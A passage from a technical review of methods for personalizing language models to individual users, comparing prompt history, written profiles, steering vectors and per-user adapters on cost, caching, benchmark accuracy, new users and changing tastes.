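| Written insights | Have a model read the history and describe the user | A page of text or less | Process the description as extra text | Rewrite the description | Text in and out |
| Steering | Produce contrasting texts and record hidden states | One or two vectors per edited layer | A few vector operations | Recompute the vectors | Hidden states |
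| Tuning, with one adapter per user | Train the adapter | Megabytes of weights | Load and apply the adapter | Train again | Weights |

The last row doesn't apply to a shared model such as ALOE's. Once the developer has trained it, a new user needs no extra setup or storage, but the model has to learn about that user from the conversation.

Costs also vary within a family. In the independent test of CHAMELEON, the model wrote 16 practice answers for each user, while StyleVector needs one neutral text for every record. StyleVector is easier to update because its vector is an average. A system can add a new record without processing the old ones again:

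$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{d - v_{\text{old}}}{n+1}$$

Here *n* is the number of old records and *d* is the difference in hidden states computed from the new record. With 20 old records, the vector moves 1/21 of the way toward *d*. CHAMELEON would have to refit both of its directions, because each depends on all the practice answers.

### A worked illustration

The figures below are illustrative, not measured. Suppose Ana asks 50 questions a day, and the model has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, each stored in two bytes. Her adapter has rank 8, like the earlier LoRA example, and changes two matrices in every layer.

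| What the system adds | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens of history per query | 1,000 × 50 | 50,000 extra input tokens a day |
| One steering vector | 4,096 × 2 bytes | About 8 KB per edited layer |
| A rank-8 adapter | 65,536 numbers × 2 matrices × 32 layers × 2 bytes | About 8 MB |

For a million users like Ana, the adapters take up about 8 TB. CHAMELEON might use two vectors in every layer for each user, which would take up about 0.5 TB. Each user's 1,000 tokens of history are only about 4 KB of text, but the model has to process them again for each query.

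Vectors and adapters add little arithmetic once they are in memory. One layer of a model with seven billion weights does roughly 400 million operations per token. CHAMELEON's two edits add about 33,000 and the adapter about 260,000, each less than 0.1 percent of the layer's total.

Steering saves tokens only if the vector replaces text in the prompt. StyleVector can work without records in the prompt. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, CHAMELEON's prompts seem to have included both the selected history and the insights, so it needed a long prompt as well as the computation for steering.

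### What prompt caching changes

Many providers now offer prompt caching. They store the model's intermediate results for the start of a prompt and charge less when a later prompt begins with the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the standard price of reading cached text as 0.1 times the normal input price. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 charge 0.05 times, and some Fable and Mythos models charge 0.025 times.

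Storing the text costs 25 percent extra, according to Google Cloud's *Prompt caching*, which covers Claude models on its platform. The stored text expires five minutes after its last use, so the saving depends on when Ana asks her questions. The table converts her daily bill for 1,000 tokens of history into tokens at the normal price, using the standard factor of 0.1.

| Ana's 50 queries | Equivalent tokens at the normal price |
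|---|---|
| Without caching | 50,000 |
| One long session, with gaps under five minutes | 6,150 |
| Ten separate sessions of five queries each | 16,500 |
| Every query more than five minutes after the last | 62,500 |

In the last case caching costs more than it saves, because the system stores the text 50 times, with a charge each time, and never reuses it. A longer cache lifetime can help. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)*, an older page, lists one-hour storage at twice the input price. If no gap in Ana's day exceeded an hour, her bill would equal the price of 6,900 tokens.

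These sums are small for one person. The same page lists an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, at $3 per million input tokens. At that price, Ana's history costs 15 cents a day without caching and about 2 cents with caching in one long session. For a million users, the difference is about $130,000 a day.

The minimum length for caching is around 1,024 tokens and varies by model, according to spinchange's personal notes, *Anthropic Prompt Caching*. Ana's 1,000 tokens might therefore have to be cached together with the system's general instructions.

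Caching works only when the text is identical each time, so it suits a user profile or a fixed set of records better than retrieval, which usually picks different records for each query. If cached tokens are billed at 0.1 times the normal price, reading 10,000 of them costs as much as processing 1,000 new ones. In a long session, a system could include ten times as much history as retrieval would for about the same price, although more history doesn't always improve the answer.

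### Retrieval and adapters on LaMP

Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tested both approaches on all seven LaMP tasks with FlanT5-XXL. They trained each adapter only on its own user's records, so one person's data couldn't leak into another's model. For retrieval, they put four records in the prompt. Their best retrieval method, RSPG, is the trained selector of retrievers described earlier.

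| Task and measure | No personalization | Adapter | BM25 | RSPG | RSPG and adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.626 | 0.672 | 0.671 |
| Movie tagging, accuracy | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.387 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| Product rating, MAE (lower is better) | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| News headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.186 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.480 | 0.479 |
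| Email subject lines, ROUGE-1 | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.412 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
| Tweet paraphrasing, ROUGE-1 | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.461 | 0.460 |

The adapters in the table have rank 64, the largest size tested, and smaller ones did about as well. Salemi and Zamani report average gains of 1.07 percent for adapters, 14.92 percent for retrieval and 15.98 percent for both together. The retrieval figure relies on RSPG, which needs training. BM25, which needs none, still gained about 8 percent on average over the 13 measures in the paper, far more than the adapters.

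The adapters also took a lot of storage and compute. Salemi and Zamani trained 37,560 adapters, which took up about 18 TB. The whole project used over 10,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 16 GPU-minutes per adapter. A rank-8 adapter for this model takes up 55 MB, much more than the 8 MB in the illustration, partly because Salemi and Zamani adapted more matrices. But a full copy of the model for each user would take up 45 GB.

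Adapters did surprisingly little here, since OPPU's clearly improved movie tagging. Two differences may explain this. OPPU's base model had already learned the task from other people's data, so each personal adapter only had to learn how its user differed from others. OPPU's test users also had long histories, while the average user in Salemi and Zamani's tweet task had only 16 records.

Adapters did better in a newer comparison. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested OPPU, BM25 retrieval and written profiles with Qwen3-8B.

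| Task and measure | No personalization | BM25 | Written profile | OPPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 0.518 | 0.441 | 0.562 | 0.556 |
| Movie tagging, accuracy | 0.375 | 0.381 | 0.393 | 0.425 |
| Product rating, MAE (lower is better) | 0.516 | 0.615 | 0.435 | 0.347 |
| News headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.146 | 0.165 | 0.164 | 0.152 |
| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.426 | 0.459 | 0.415 | 0.426 |
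| Tweet paraphrasing, ROUGE-1 | 0.497 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.498 |

OPPU beat retrieval on the first three tasks and lost to it on the three writing tasks. Its lead over retrieval may be exaggerated, because retrieval did worse than using no history on citations and ratings, while other studies found that retrieval helped. The profile did about as well as OPPU on citations and better on two of the three writing tasks, and it needs no per-user training.

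### Does a longer history favor adapters?

Salemi and Zamani also checked whether the benefit depended on how many records a user had. With adapters, users with longer histories were more likely to see an improvement in five of the seven tasks. With retrieval, the overall trend was the opposite, perhaps because good records are harder to find in a long history. They conclude that retrieval suits users with little data, while adapters need more.

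The evidence for this is weak. The analysis counted each user as better or worse off, ignored the size of the change, and left out everyone whose score stayed the same. Users with long histories may also differ in other ways. The trend didn't hold for paper titles, and Salemi and Zamani suspect this is because senior researchers have long lists of papers that other people mostly wrote. An adapter trained on such a list learns the style of the user's colleagues. In 17 of the 18 cases where the adapter made a title worse, the user wasn't the main author of most papers in their history.

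### PUR and scattered histories

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate*, argue that how similar a user's records are to one another matters more than how many there are. Someone who tags only slow science fiction has a concentrated history, while someone who watches a bit of everything has a scattered one. They turn each record into a vector and compute a concentration score:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos(v_j, v_c) + \pi h$$

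The central record *v_c* is the one whose fifth-nearest neighbor is closest, so it lies where the records are most crowded. The cosine measures how similar each record is to *v_c*. The second term keeps a few outliers from obscuring that the other records are tightly clustered. It uses π, the share of records that are clear outliers, and *h*, the gap between the median similarity and the similarity at the fifth percentile. If the average similarity is 0.74, a tenth of the records are outliers and the gap is 0.2, the score is 0.76.

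Their method, PUR (PEFT Union RAG), divides the history between an adapter and a retriever.

1. It ranks the records by their similarity to the central one.
2. It trains the user's adapter on the top share, from 30 percent for the most scattered histories to 80 percent for the most concentrated.
3. It leaves the remaining records for retrieval.
4. If a new query is at least as close to the center as the least similar training record, the adapted model answers directly. Otherwise the system retrieves records first.

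Yang and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B. They sorted users into nine bands by concentration and took the ten users with the longest histories from each band. The table shows results for the lowest, middle and highest bands. Movie-tagging accuracy is in percent, and ROUGE-1 scores for titles are multiplied by 100.

| Task and concentration | Adapter | Retrieval | Both, using all records | PUR |
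|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tagging, 0.66–0.68 | 52.7 | 59.4 | 57.8 | 60.9 |
| Movie tagging, 0.74–0.76 | 55.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 66.9 |
| Movie tagging, 0.82–0.84 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| Paper titles, 0.66–0.68 | 46.2 | 48.2 | 47.3 | 49.1 |
| Paper titles, 0.74–0.76 | 48.3 | 49.0 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Paper titles, 0.82–0.84 | 50.1 | 49.8 | 50.5 | 51.2 |

For scattered histories, retrieval alone beat both the adapter and the combination of the two. The adapter beat retrieval only in the top two bands. When Yang and colleagues compared longer and shorter histories within the same band, the ranking of the methods hardly changed. This doesn't necessarily contradict Salemi and Zamani, because a test that selects the longest histories provides little evidence about people with only a few records.

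Retrieval was slower than the adapter. For one user's film tags, an answer took 0.85 seconds with the adapter and 1.75 seconds with four retrieved records. Retrieval also more than doubled the time for two other users, or nearly doubled it when the task was writing titles. Most of the delay came from processing the longer prompt, because searching one person's records is quick. PUR took 1.41 seconds for the user with the most scattered history and 0.93 seconds for the user with the most concentrated history, who needed retrieval for only about a sixth of the queries.

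PUR's lead in accuracy is less certain. The PUR scores in the table come from the best of nine ways to split the records, and that split was chosen using the same test queries. The paper gives detailed results for three users. The percentages imply about 90 film queries per user, and PUR beat the next-best method by only two correct answers for each. The test on four further LaMP tasks is fairer because the split was fixed in advance, and PUR still came first. The adapters may also have been undertrained. Yang and colleagues trained them for three passes over the data, whereas Salemi and Zamani used 50 passes and a learning rate 50 times higher.

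A developer also can't simply copy the thresholds, because the scores depend on the embedding model. One group of users scored 0.68 to 0.70 with one model and 0.79 to 0.80 with another.

### When the adapter is slower

Adapters don't always save time. Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personal Memory*, measured speed and memory with Qwen3-8B on PersonaMem. This benchmark asks multiple-choice questions about 20 users, each with about 32,000 tokens of past chats. Their own method learns about 65,000 numbers per user. A shared network turns these into eight vectors tailored to each question, and the frozen model processes the vectors as if they were extra words. The memory column shows the GPU memory used by the model's intermediate results for the prompt.

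| Method | Accuracy | Prompt length in tokens | Memory for the prompt | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 53.3% | 25,943 | 3,648 MB | 3.81 |
| Eight retrieved passages | 44.5% | 2,232 | 314 MB | 1.79 |
| Adapter | 44.3% | 404 | 57 MB | 5.44 |
| Latent Personal Memory | 48.2% | 412 | 57 MB | 0.88 |

The adapter had the shortest prompt but took three times as long as retrieval. Das and colleagues don't explain why. The adapter adds too little arithmetic to account for the slowdown, so the cause may be the software, longer answers, or the time taken to load each adapter. Salemi and Zamani identify loading time as a major overhead when serving many users. Yang and colleagues' result therefore shows what an adapter can save when the system runs it efficiently.

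Using the full history was most accurate here, but it took up 64 times as much memory as the adapter's prompt. With histories of about 128,000 tokens, it was less accurate than Latent Personal Memory. When questions concern facts from past conversations, keeping the text works better than using an adapter. In Das and colleagues' tests on LoCoMo, a benchmark of such questions, accuracy was 71.1 percent with the full conversation in the prompt, 51.4 percent with retrieval and 33.1 percent with an adapter.

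### CHAMELEON's timed test

Zhang and colleagues claim that CHAMELEON works better than tuning when time is short. They tested CHAMELEON, DPO and ALOE on movie tagging with time limits of about 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes, using a machine with eight A100 GPUs. They report that CHAMELEON gave stable gains over the untuned model at every time limit, while DPO and ALOE did poorly because they could process few examples in that time.

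This test favored CHAMELEON, although an equal time limit is a reasonable way to compare methods that must be ready quickly. About half of ALOE's training examples came from CodeAct, a dataset of tasks that models solve by writing code. ALOE's original recipe includes such data, but here it took time away from training on movie tags. ALOE also processed 48 examples per GPU between updates to its weights. At the shortest limit, it saw 7 percent of the movie-tagging data. If the full set has about 5,000 examples, as in LaMP's time-based version, ALOE made at most about 15 updates in that run and had barely started to learn.

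DPO had a better chance, since it got through 40 percent of the data at the shortest time limit and all of it at the longest, 40 minutes. A lack of examples therefore can't explain its 40-minute result, but it made only one pass through the data, and more training might have helped.

The times also aren't short. If a run used all eight GPUs, 40 minutes is more than five GPU-hours, which is too much for the "instant personalization" that the test is meant to represent. That much compute would be acceptable if many users shared it. A retrieval system is ready as soon as it has indexed the records, so it would have been the natural competitor in a speed test, but Zhang and colleagues didn't include one.

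### How many records does CHAMELEON need?

Zhang and colleagues also ran CHAMELEON with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 records per user on movie tagging and product ratings. The improvement was limited with few records and shrank again with too many. They suggest that a short history leads the model to write inaccurate insights, while a long one brings in irrelevant or outdated records.

Another reason may be that CHAMELEON picks the most extreme records first, so raising the number adds less distinctive ones. More records also make the prompt longer, and the test doesn't separate the effect of a longer prompt from that of changes in the steering vectors. *Less Is Personal* found that retrieving too many records can lower quality.

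Zhang and colleagues write that CHAMELEON can start from "as little as a single sample", but this test didn't go below five records per user. It also kept the number of users in the group constant. If the users shared one pair of directions, a group of 20 with five records each would supply 100 records. The result therefore doesn't show that five records from Ana would be enough to compute directions for her alone.

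### Which constraint decides?

A developer using a closed model that accepts only text can't edit hidden states or load an adapter unless the provider offers fine-tuning, so the choice is between putting the user's records in the prompt and putting a written profile there. Caching the profile or the full history is cheap when people ask many questions in one session. When they ask one question every few hours, the text has to be short, and a few retrieved records or an uncached profile will usually cost less.

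For a new user, the amount of data determines which approach to use, regardless of the model. Ten tweets of 30 tokens each add only 300 tokens to the prompt, so the system can include them all. Training an adapter on so little data makes sense only if the model has already learned the task from other people's data.

When the developer runs an open model and users are very active, the time per query matters most. Suppose an adapter saves 0.9 seconds per answer, as it did for one of PUR's users. It would make up for its training time after about 22 queries if training took 20 seconds, as in the Profile-to-PEFT experiments, but only after more than 1,000 if training took 16 minutes, as it did for Salemi and Zamani. Each retraining adds more time to recover. These times come from different models and hardware, so the estimates are rough. Adapters are therefore most attractive for heavy users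 whose records are similar and whose habits are stable.

With millions of occasional users, the choice depends on set-up and storage costs, and most adapters would be used too little to justify theirs. Text is again the safest choice. Steering vectors are small enough to store for everyone, but none of these comparisons measures their speed and quality against good retrieval. The case for steering is strongest when a developer controls the model, needs short prompts and can't afford to train an adapter for each user.

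## Does the personalization carry over to new users, topics and changed tastes?

A method that works on Ana's film tags may fail for someone whose data wasn't used to build it. It may also fail for Ana when she asks about something her history doesn't cover, or after her tastes have changed. A method can solve one of these problems without solving the others.

### New users

New users may have a history that the developers didn't use when they built the method, or they may have almost no history (the cold-start problem). Prompting with a user's own records works the same way for anyone who has records. Methods that learn from a group of users in advance may not carry over to people outside that group. Profile-to-PEFT can generate an adapter for someone outside the group, but only from that person's history.

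To test the shared version of CHAMELEON on unseen users, Zhang and colleagues computed the two directions from 100 randomly chosen users, used them to steer the model for other people, and averaged the results over different groups of 100. They also tested ALOE on people outside its training data. In the table, the share of the gain kept is CHAMELEON's improvement over the plain model for unseen users, divided by its improvement in the main experiment.

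| Model and measure | Plain | CHAMELEON, main experiment | CHAMELEON, unseen users | Share of gain kept | ALOE, unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B** | | | | | |
| Movie tagging, accuracy | 0.198 | 0.396 | 0.363 | 83% | 0.227 |
| Product rating, MAE (lower is better) | 0.497 | 0.407 | 0.442 | 61% | 0.522 |
| Tweet paraphrasing, ROUGE-1 | 0.354 | 0.381 | 0.377 | 85% | 0.185 |
| **Flan-T5 XXL** | | | | | |
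| Movie tagging, accuracy | 0.238 | 0.420 | 0.390 | 84% | 0.109 |
| Product rating, MAE (lower is better) | 0.456 | 0.400 | 0.413 | 77% | 0.544 |
| Tweet paraphrasing, ROUGE-1 | 0.333 | 0.429 | 0.420 | 91% | 0.251 |

CHAMELEON kept 61 to 91 percent of its gain on these measures, but much less on RMSE, the other measure for product ratings. With Mistral, it kept only 32 percent of the RMSE gain, and with Flan-T5, its RMSE of 0.839 was worse than the plain model's 0.818. Directions taken from other people probably caused more large errors.

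CHAMELEON beat ALOE on all 12 measures, but ALOE did worse than the plain model on 10 of them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ALOE overfitted to its training users, but that may not be the whole explanation. With Flan-T5, ALOE's movie-tagging accuracy was 0.109, not far above the 0.067 expected from random guessing. A model that has learned to tag films for some people should be more accurate than that for other people.

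### Is the shared direction about the task or the user?

Suppose that each user's ideal direction is the sum of a part *s* that everyone shares and a personal part δ_u. Averaging over *N* users gives

$$\bar{v} = s + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\delta_u$$

If the personal parts are unrelated and equally long, their average across *N* users is about 1/√*N* as long as one of them. With 100 users, the average is a tenth as long, while the shared part stays the same. CHAMELEON uses SVD and a probe instead of an average, but pooling users should have a similar effect.

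Directions computed from 100 other users kept most of CHAMELEON's gain, so much of the edit may adapt the model to the task rather than to each person's taste. For example, it might make the model stick to the listed tags or write in the style of a tweet.

Zhang and colleagues explain this differently. They say CHAMELEON draws on other users "with similar characteristics and preferences", but they chose the 100 users at random, not for similarity. Whatever the group has in common with the new user is probably common to most people in LaMP, so the edit would fit the model to an average user. A shared direction would still capture a real preference if, for example, most people tag films about robots "thought-provoking" where the plain model would output "sci-fi".

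The paper also doesn't say clearly what the prompts for unseen users contained. It describes these users as having no history, but LaMP supplies a history for every test user. If the prompts included that history, they could have provided all the personal information, and the edit could have added only what users have in common. If they didn't, CHAMELEON had no information about each user and still beat a plain model that had the user's history, which would be even stronger evidence that the edit is about the task.

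A second experiment varied the size of the group from one user to 100, on movie tagging and product ratings. Results improved steadily as the group grew. Zhang and colleagues kept the amount of data per user constant, so 100 users supplied 100 times as many practice answers as one, and the probes may have improved only because they had more examples. They didn't report a test that kept the total number of practice answers fixed, which would show whether having more people helps. In the independent test of CHAMELEON, sharing directions across a group helped only marginally.

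### Borrowing from similar users

Another approach is to look for people who resemble the new user and borrow their records. *PersonalLLM* tested this in 2024 with simulated users, each defined by a weighted mix of ten reward models:

$$R_u(x, y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{u,b}\, r_b(x, y)$$

The experiment had 1,000 new users and a database of 10,000 earlier ones.

1. Each new user supplies a favorite and a least favorite answer to five random prompts, which may have nothing to do with the next question.
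2. The system turns these answers into vectors and averages the difference between favorite and least favorite. The result represents the user's taste.
3. It finds the 20 earlier users with the most similar tastes. Each has 50 records of the same kind.
4. From those 1,000 records, it picks the three whose prompts are closest to the new question and puts the favorite answers in the prompt of a frozen Llama-3-8B.

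This worked better than using the new user's own five records, but the gain was small. Part of the gain may have come from relevance, because the borrowed records matched the question and the user's own were random. Choosing the right users to borrow from probably helped too, since the system did best when it compared users by both their liked and disliked answers.

Borrowing should also be easier in this simulation than in real life, where people differ in far more than ten ways. The researchers drew the weights so that one or a few reward models usually dominate a user's taste, which gives a new user many close matches among the 10,000 earlier ones.

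### From gadgets to kitchens

Someone who is new to one kind of product may have a long history with others. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with reviews written by real Amazon customers. The model had to predict a customer's star rating for a home or kitchen product from information about the product. This is harder than LaMP-3, where the model predicts the rating from the customer's review. The table shows the average error in stars.

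| History in the prompt | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Electronics | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Books, electronics and personal care | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Home and kitchen | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment that may have included different customers, so it gives only a rough idea of how much a history on the right topic would add.

Electronics reviews helped a lot, while book reviews made little difference on many measures. Zhang, Wei and colleagues think this is because electronics have more in common with kitchen products than books do, such as the importance of brand and durability. If the model had learned only how generously each customer rates products, book reviews should have helped about as much as electronics reviews, unless people judge books by different standards.

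Condensing a mixed history also helped. With records from all three other categories, a memory system that stores linked notes reduced GPT-5's error from 0.354 to 0.316. Another system, which summarizes the history, raised GPT-5's product-ranking score (NDCG@3) from 0.299 to 0.355.

### When the history seems unrelated to the question

Electronics and kitchen products call for similar judgments, but *VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the history and the needed preference have almost nothing in common on the surface. Language models invented the benchmark's 3,504 people and wrote their 12,239 conversations with a chatbot about work and leisure. The model being tested has to use these conversations for two tasks.

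- **Coping with distress:** The user describes an upsetting event. The model must work out the user's main personality trait from earlier conversations, such as a chat about sports, and offer a way of coping that suits people with that trait.
- **Job and interests:** The model must judge whether the user's occupation matches the interests that the user's leisure activities suggest.

A search for records similar to the question won't find the evidence, because a chat about sports doesn't resemble a message about a family argument. The table gives averages over six models. Random guessing would score 50 percent on the second task.

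| What the model had | Right coping strategy | Word overlap with the reference answer, ROUGE-L | Job and interests, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 21.5% | 17.5 | 50.0% |
| Full history | 18.4% | 17.0 | 60.8% |
| Written summary of the user | 24.2% | 17.6 | 62.2% |
| Records retrieved by shared words | 21.5% | 17.5 | 55.5% |
| Records retrieved by meaning | 22.7% | 17.5 | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning on other users | 18.0% | 26.7 | 84.0% |

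Written summaries worked best among the methods that leave the model frozen. They don't depend on the question, so they can describe a person's character or job even when no single record seems relevant. But the test set has only 128 users, and each model chose the correct strategy for only about three or four more of them with summaries than with no history.

Fine-tuning helped greatly with the second task, even though the occupations in the test were new to the models. On the first task, it made answers sound much more like the reference answers, but the models chose the right strategy less often than with no history. The fine-tuned models were mostly smaller than the frozen ones, so the comparison isn't exact.

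Jiang, Deng and colleagues then made the first task easier for two fine-tuned models. When the history stated the user's preferred strategy, both were right every time. When the models were given a trait and had to choose a matching strategy, they scored 57 and 68 percent. Training on worked explanations that named the trait and the matching strategy raised accuracy by about 44 points. The main difficulty was therefore learning which strategies match which traits.

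This link is a tendency across groups, so an individual anxious person may not want the strategy that anxious people use on average. Jiang, Deng and colleagues warn against letting such patterns override what a user has asked for. A low score on the first task means that a model failed to apply the benchmark's rule. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model would give a real person bad support.

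Preferences about the form of an answer carry over more easily. UPSHIFT's vectors still helped on ten new topics, probably because a wish for concrete detail applies to most questions.

### Memories that go out of date

In 2025, *Know Me, Respond to Me* introduced PersonaMem, which tests whether a model can pick the answer that suits a user's current situation after the user's preferences have changed. Then-leading models such as GPT-4.1 and o1 were right only about half the time. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) made the preferences implicit, and a four-billion-parameter model trained on the task with reinforcement learning outperformed GPT-5. The paper attributes success more to reasoning about the user than to handling long texts.

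*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how assistants handle changes that users never announce. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The assistant should then stop assuming that they cycle to work, even though the second message doesn't refer to cycling. The benchmark places 400 such cases in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens and tests each case in three ways.

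- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with a false premise asks for a bike maintenance plan, "since the user rides a bike every day".
- An open request asks for a commuting plan and mentions neither the bike nor the leg.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
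| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| LightMem, with GPT-4o mini | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM, with GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually noticed a change when asked about it directly, but tended to accept questions that assumed the old situation. It also did worse when a change in one part of the user's life affected another, as with the leg and the commute. It scored 69 percent on direct questions about such cases, compared with 92 percent when both messages were about the same thing, such as the user's address.

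Better retrieval alone wouldn't fix this. LightMem, a memory system, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5 percent of the direct questions, but it ranked the old evidence first for 88 percent of them. It rarely marked old entries as outdated when it stored new information, so both versions stayed in memory and the answering model had to choose between them.

CUPMEM, which Chao and colleagues built, makes this decision when the new information arrives. A language model checks old entries, including those on related subjects, and decides whether to keep, retire or replace each one, or mark it as uncertain. CUPMEM handles false premises well but was right on only 37.5 percent of open requests, well below Gemini. Chao and colleagues also designed the benchmark, so CUPMEM may suit its cases better than others.

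A later paper, *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026), adds a step that repairs draft answers to reflect a change in the user's situation. This raised the score on STALE from 0.686 to 0.736, with most of the gain coming from open requests, but it did not help on a harder set of cases.

Models do better when they only have to update the stored text. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to update a list of facts about a user from a new conversation, then compared the result with a list that people had checked. The best model, GPT-5.2, reached an F1 of 0.779, not far from the 0.844 that two human annotators reached when compared with each other. GPT-5.2 may have had an advantage because it also helped create the test material.

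### A new taste or a passing need?

A system can also react too quickly. If Ana looks at hiking boots for a week before a trip, she may not want to see boots for the rest of the year. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this by having a system rank posts before and after a short-term interest ends. In another task, the system has to make a local recommendation after the user has moved to a new city without mentioning it. The researchers built the benchmark from more than a million anonymized social media events and report that current AI agents still handle only a limited part of it.

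Their method of identifying preferences suggests how much evidence this takes. Each supporting action counts for 1 point if it is explicit, such as a like, and 0.5 if it is implicit, such as watching a video to the end. The system accepts a long-term preference at 20 points of explicit evidence, such as 20 likes, or 50 points of implicit evidence, such as 100 videos watched to the end. A short-term interest needs only 3 points. The researchers chose these thresholds for their own data, but few histories in the experiments on frozen models are long enough to meet the long-term ones.

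### Forecasting the next step

*LATTE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a user's taste as changing over time and uses three steps to try to predict how it will change next.

1. For each old review, it takes the review's vector and subtracts a weighted average of the vectors of similar customers' earlier reviews of the same product. What remains is how this user differed from them.
2. A small trained network reads these differences in order and predicts the next one.
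3. A second trained network turns the prediction into a single artificial word, which the frozen model reads as part of its prompt.

Their analysis shows why using only the latest record can be a mistake. Suppose a user's taste moves by a fixed amount *g* between records and each record adds random noise with total variance *V*. For a user with *T* − 1 past records, the expected squared errors in estimating the current taste are

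$$\text{average of all records: } \frac{T^2}{4}\lVert g\rVert^2 + \frac{V}{T-1}, \qquad \text{latest record only: } \lVert g\rVert^2 + V$$

With ten past records, *V* = 1 and a taste that moves by 0.1 per record, averaging the records gives an error of about 0.40, while using only the latest record gives 1.01. If the taste moves by 0.3 per record, the errors are 2.82 and 1.09, so using only the latest record is better.

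Li, Yang and colleagues tested LATTE on Amazon reviews with a frozen Llama-3.1-8B. The scores are ROUGE-L.

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| No history | 0.176 |
| 32 retrieved reviews | 0.211 |
| A written summary | 0.214 |
| The average of the user's review vectors | 0.219 |
| The latest difference from similar customers | 0.222 |
| The average difference from similar customers | 0.240 |
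| LATTE's forecast | 0.259 |

About half of LATTE's gain over the plain average came from comparing the user with other customers, and the other half came from forecasting. Averaging the user's differences from other customers worked better than using only the latest difference, so noise was a bigger problem than changing tastes for most of these users. The two text-based methods were at a disadvantage because every vector-based method also had a trained network to pass its vectors to the model.

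LATTE can't help with most new users. It needs at least eight earlier reviews from the user and, for each product, at least four earlier reviews by others. Only 19 to 24 percent of customers met these requirements. The experiment also groups these customers together, so it doesn't show how well LATTE works for those whose tastes changed most.

### How each family handles a change

Suppose Ana preferred quiet products because her flat had thin walls, and she has now moved to a house where noise doesn't matter. Each family of methods can incorporate her new behavior, but the old preference may persist after the update.

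| Family | Why the old preference can persist |
|---|---|
| History in the prompt | Retrieval picks records that match the query, even if they are old |
| Written insights | The model that rewrites the description may not realize that the move makes "prefers quiet products" outdated |
| Steering | A few new records barely change an average over many old ones |
| Tuning, with one adapter per user | The old records are still in the training data unless the developer removes them |

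Written insights are the easiest to correct, because Ana can delete the line about quiet products herself. Adding dates to the records in a prompt would at least indicate to the model which ones are recent.

If Ana has 100 old records and adds 10 that reflect her new taste, an averaged steering vector moves only 9 percent of the way toward it. A system could instead give each new record a fixed weight α:

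$$v_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, d$$

As in StyleVector's update, *d* is the new record's difference in hidden states. With α at 0.1, ten new records move the vector 65 percent of the way toward the new taste. The drawback is that a single atypical record, such as a gift for a friend, moves the vector 10 percent of the way toward it.

Zhang and colleagues designed CHAMELEON partly for rapidly changing preferences but didn't test it on users whose preferences had changed. Its selection step also ignores dates, so it can keep an extreme record from years ago and leave out newer, more ordinary ones.

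## Do people prefer the personalized answers, and what goes wrong?

Most of the experiments so far compared answers with old records or had a language model judge them. Studies with real people are rarer and less encouraging. The most detailed, *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), used 550 existing conversations from 50 real users. The study divides personalization into three stages, in which a model extracts facts about the user from past chats, selects those relevant to a new request, and writes an answer that uses them. Three hired annotators checked each stage. They weren't the users themselves, so their judgments show how the results look to other people.

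### Are the extracted facts true?

In the first stage, Llama-3.3-70B listed each user's attributes, stable facts such as "prefers bullet points" or "is a Java developer". The annotators labeled 1,983 attributes from 47 real users and 30 users from synthetic benchmarks. They judged "an additional 22%" of the attributes from real chats problematic, which probably means 22 percentage points more than for synthetic chats. Tests on synthetic chats therefore make this stage look easier than it is.

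GPT-5.4 then sorted the 1,225 attributes that annotators had marked as uncertain or wrong, from real and synthetic chats together.

| Problem | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralization | 53.9% | "Is learning French", from one translation request |
| Missing evidence | 20.3% | A detail that the visible chat doesn't support |
| Mistaking the task for the user | 16.1% | "Has five years of marketing experience", from a fictional cover letter |
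| Describing only the current task | 6.0% | A remark about the document at hand |
| Other | 3.7% | |

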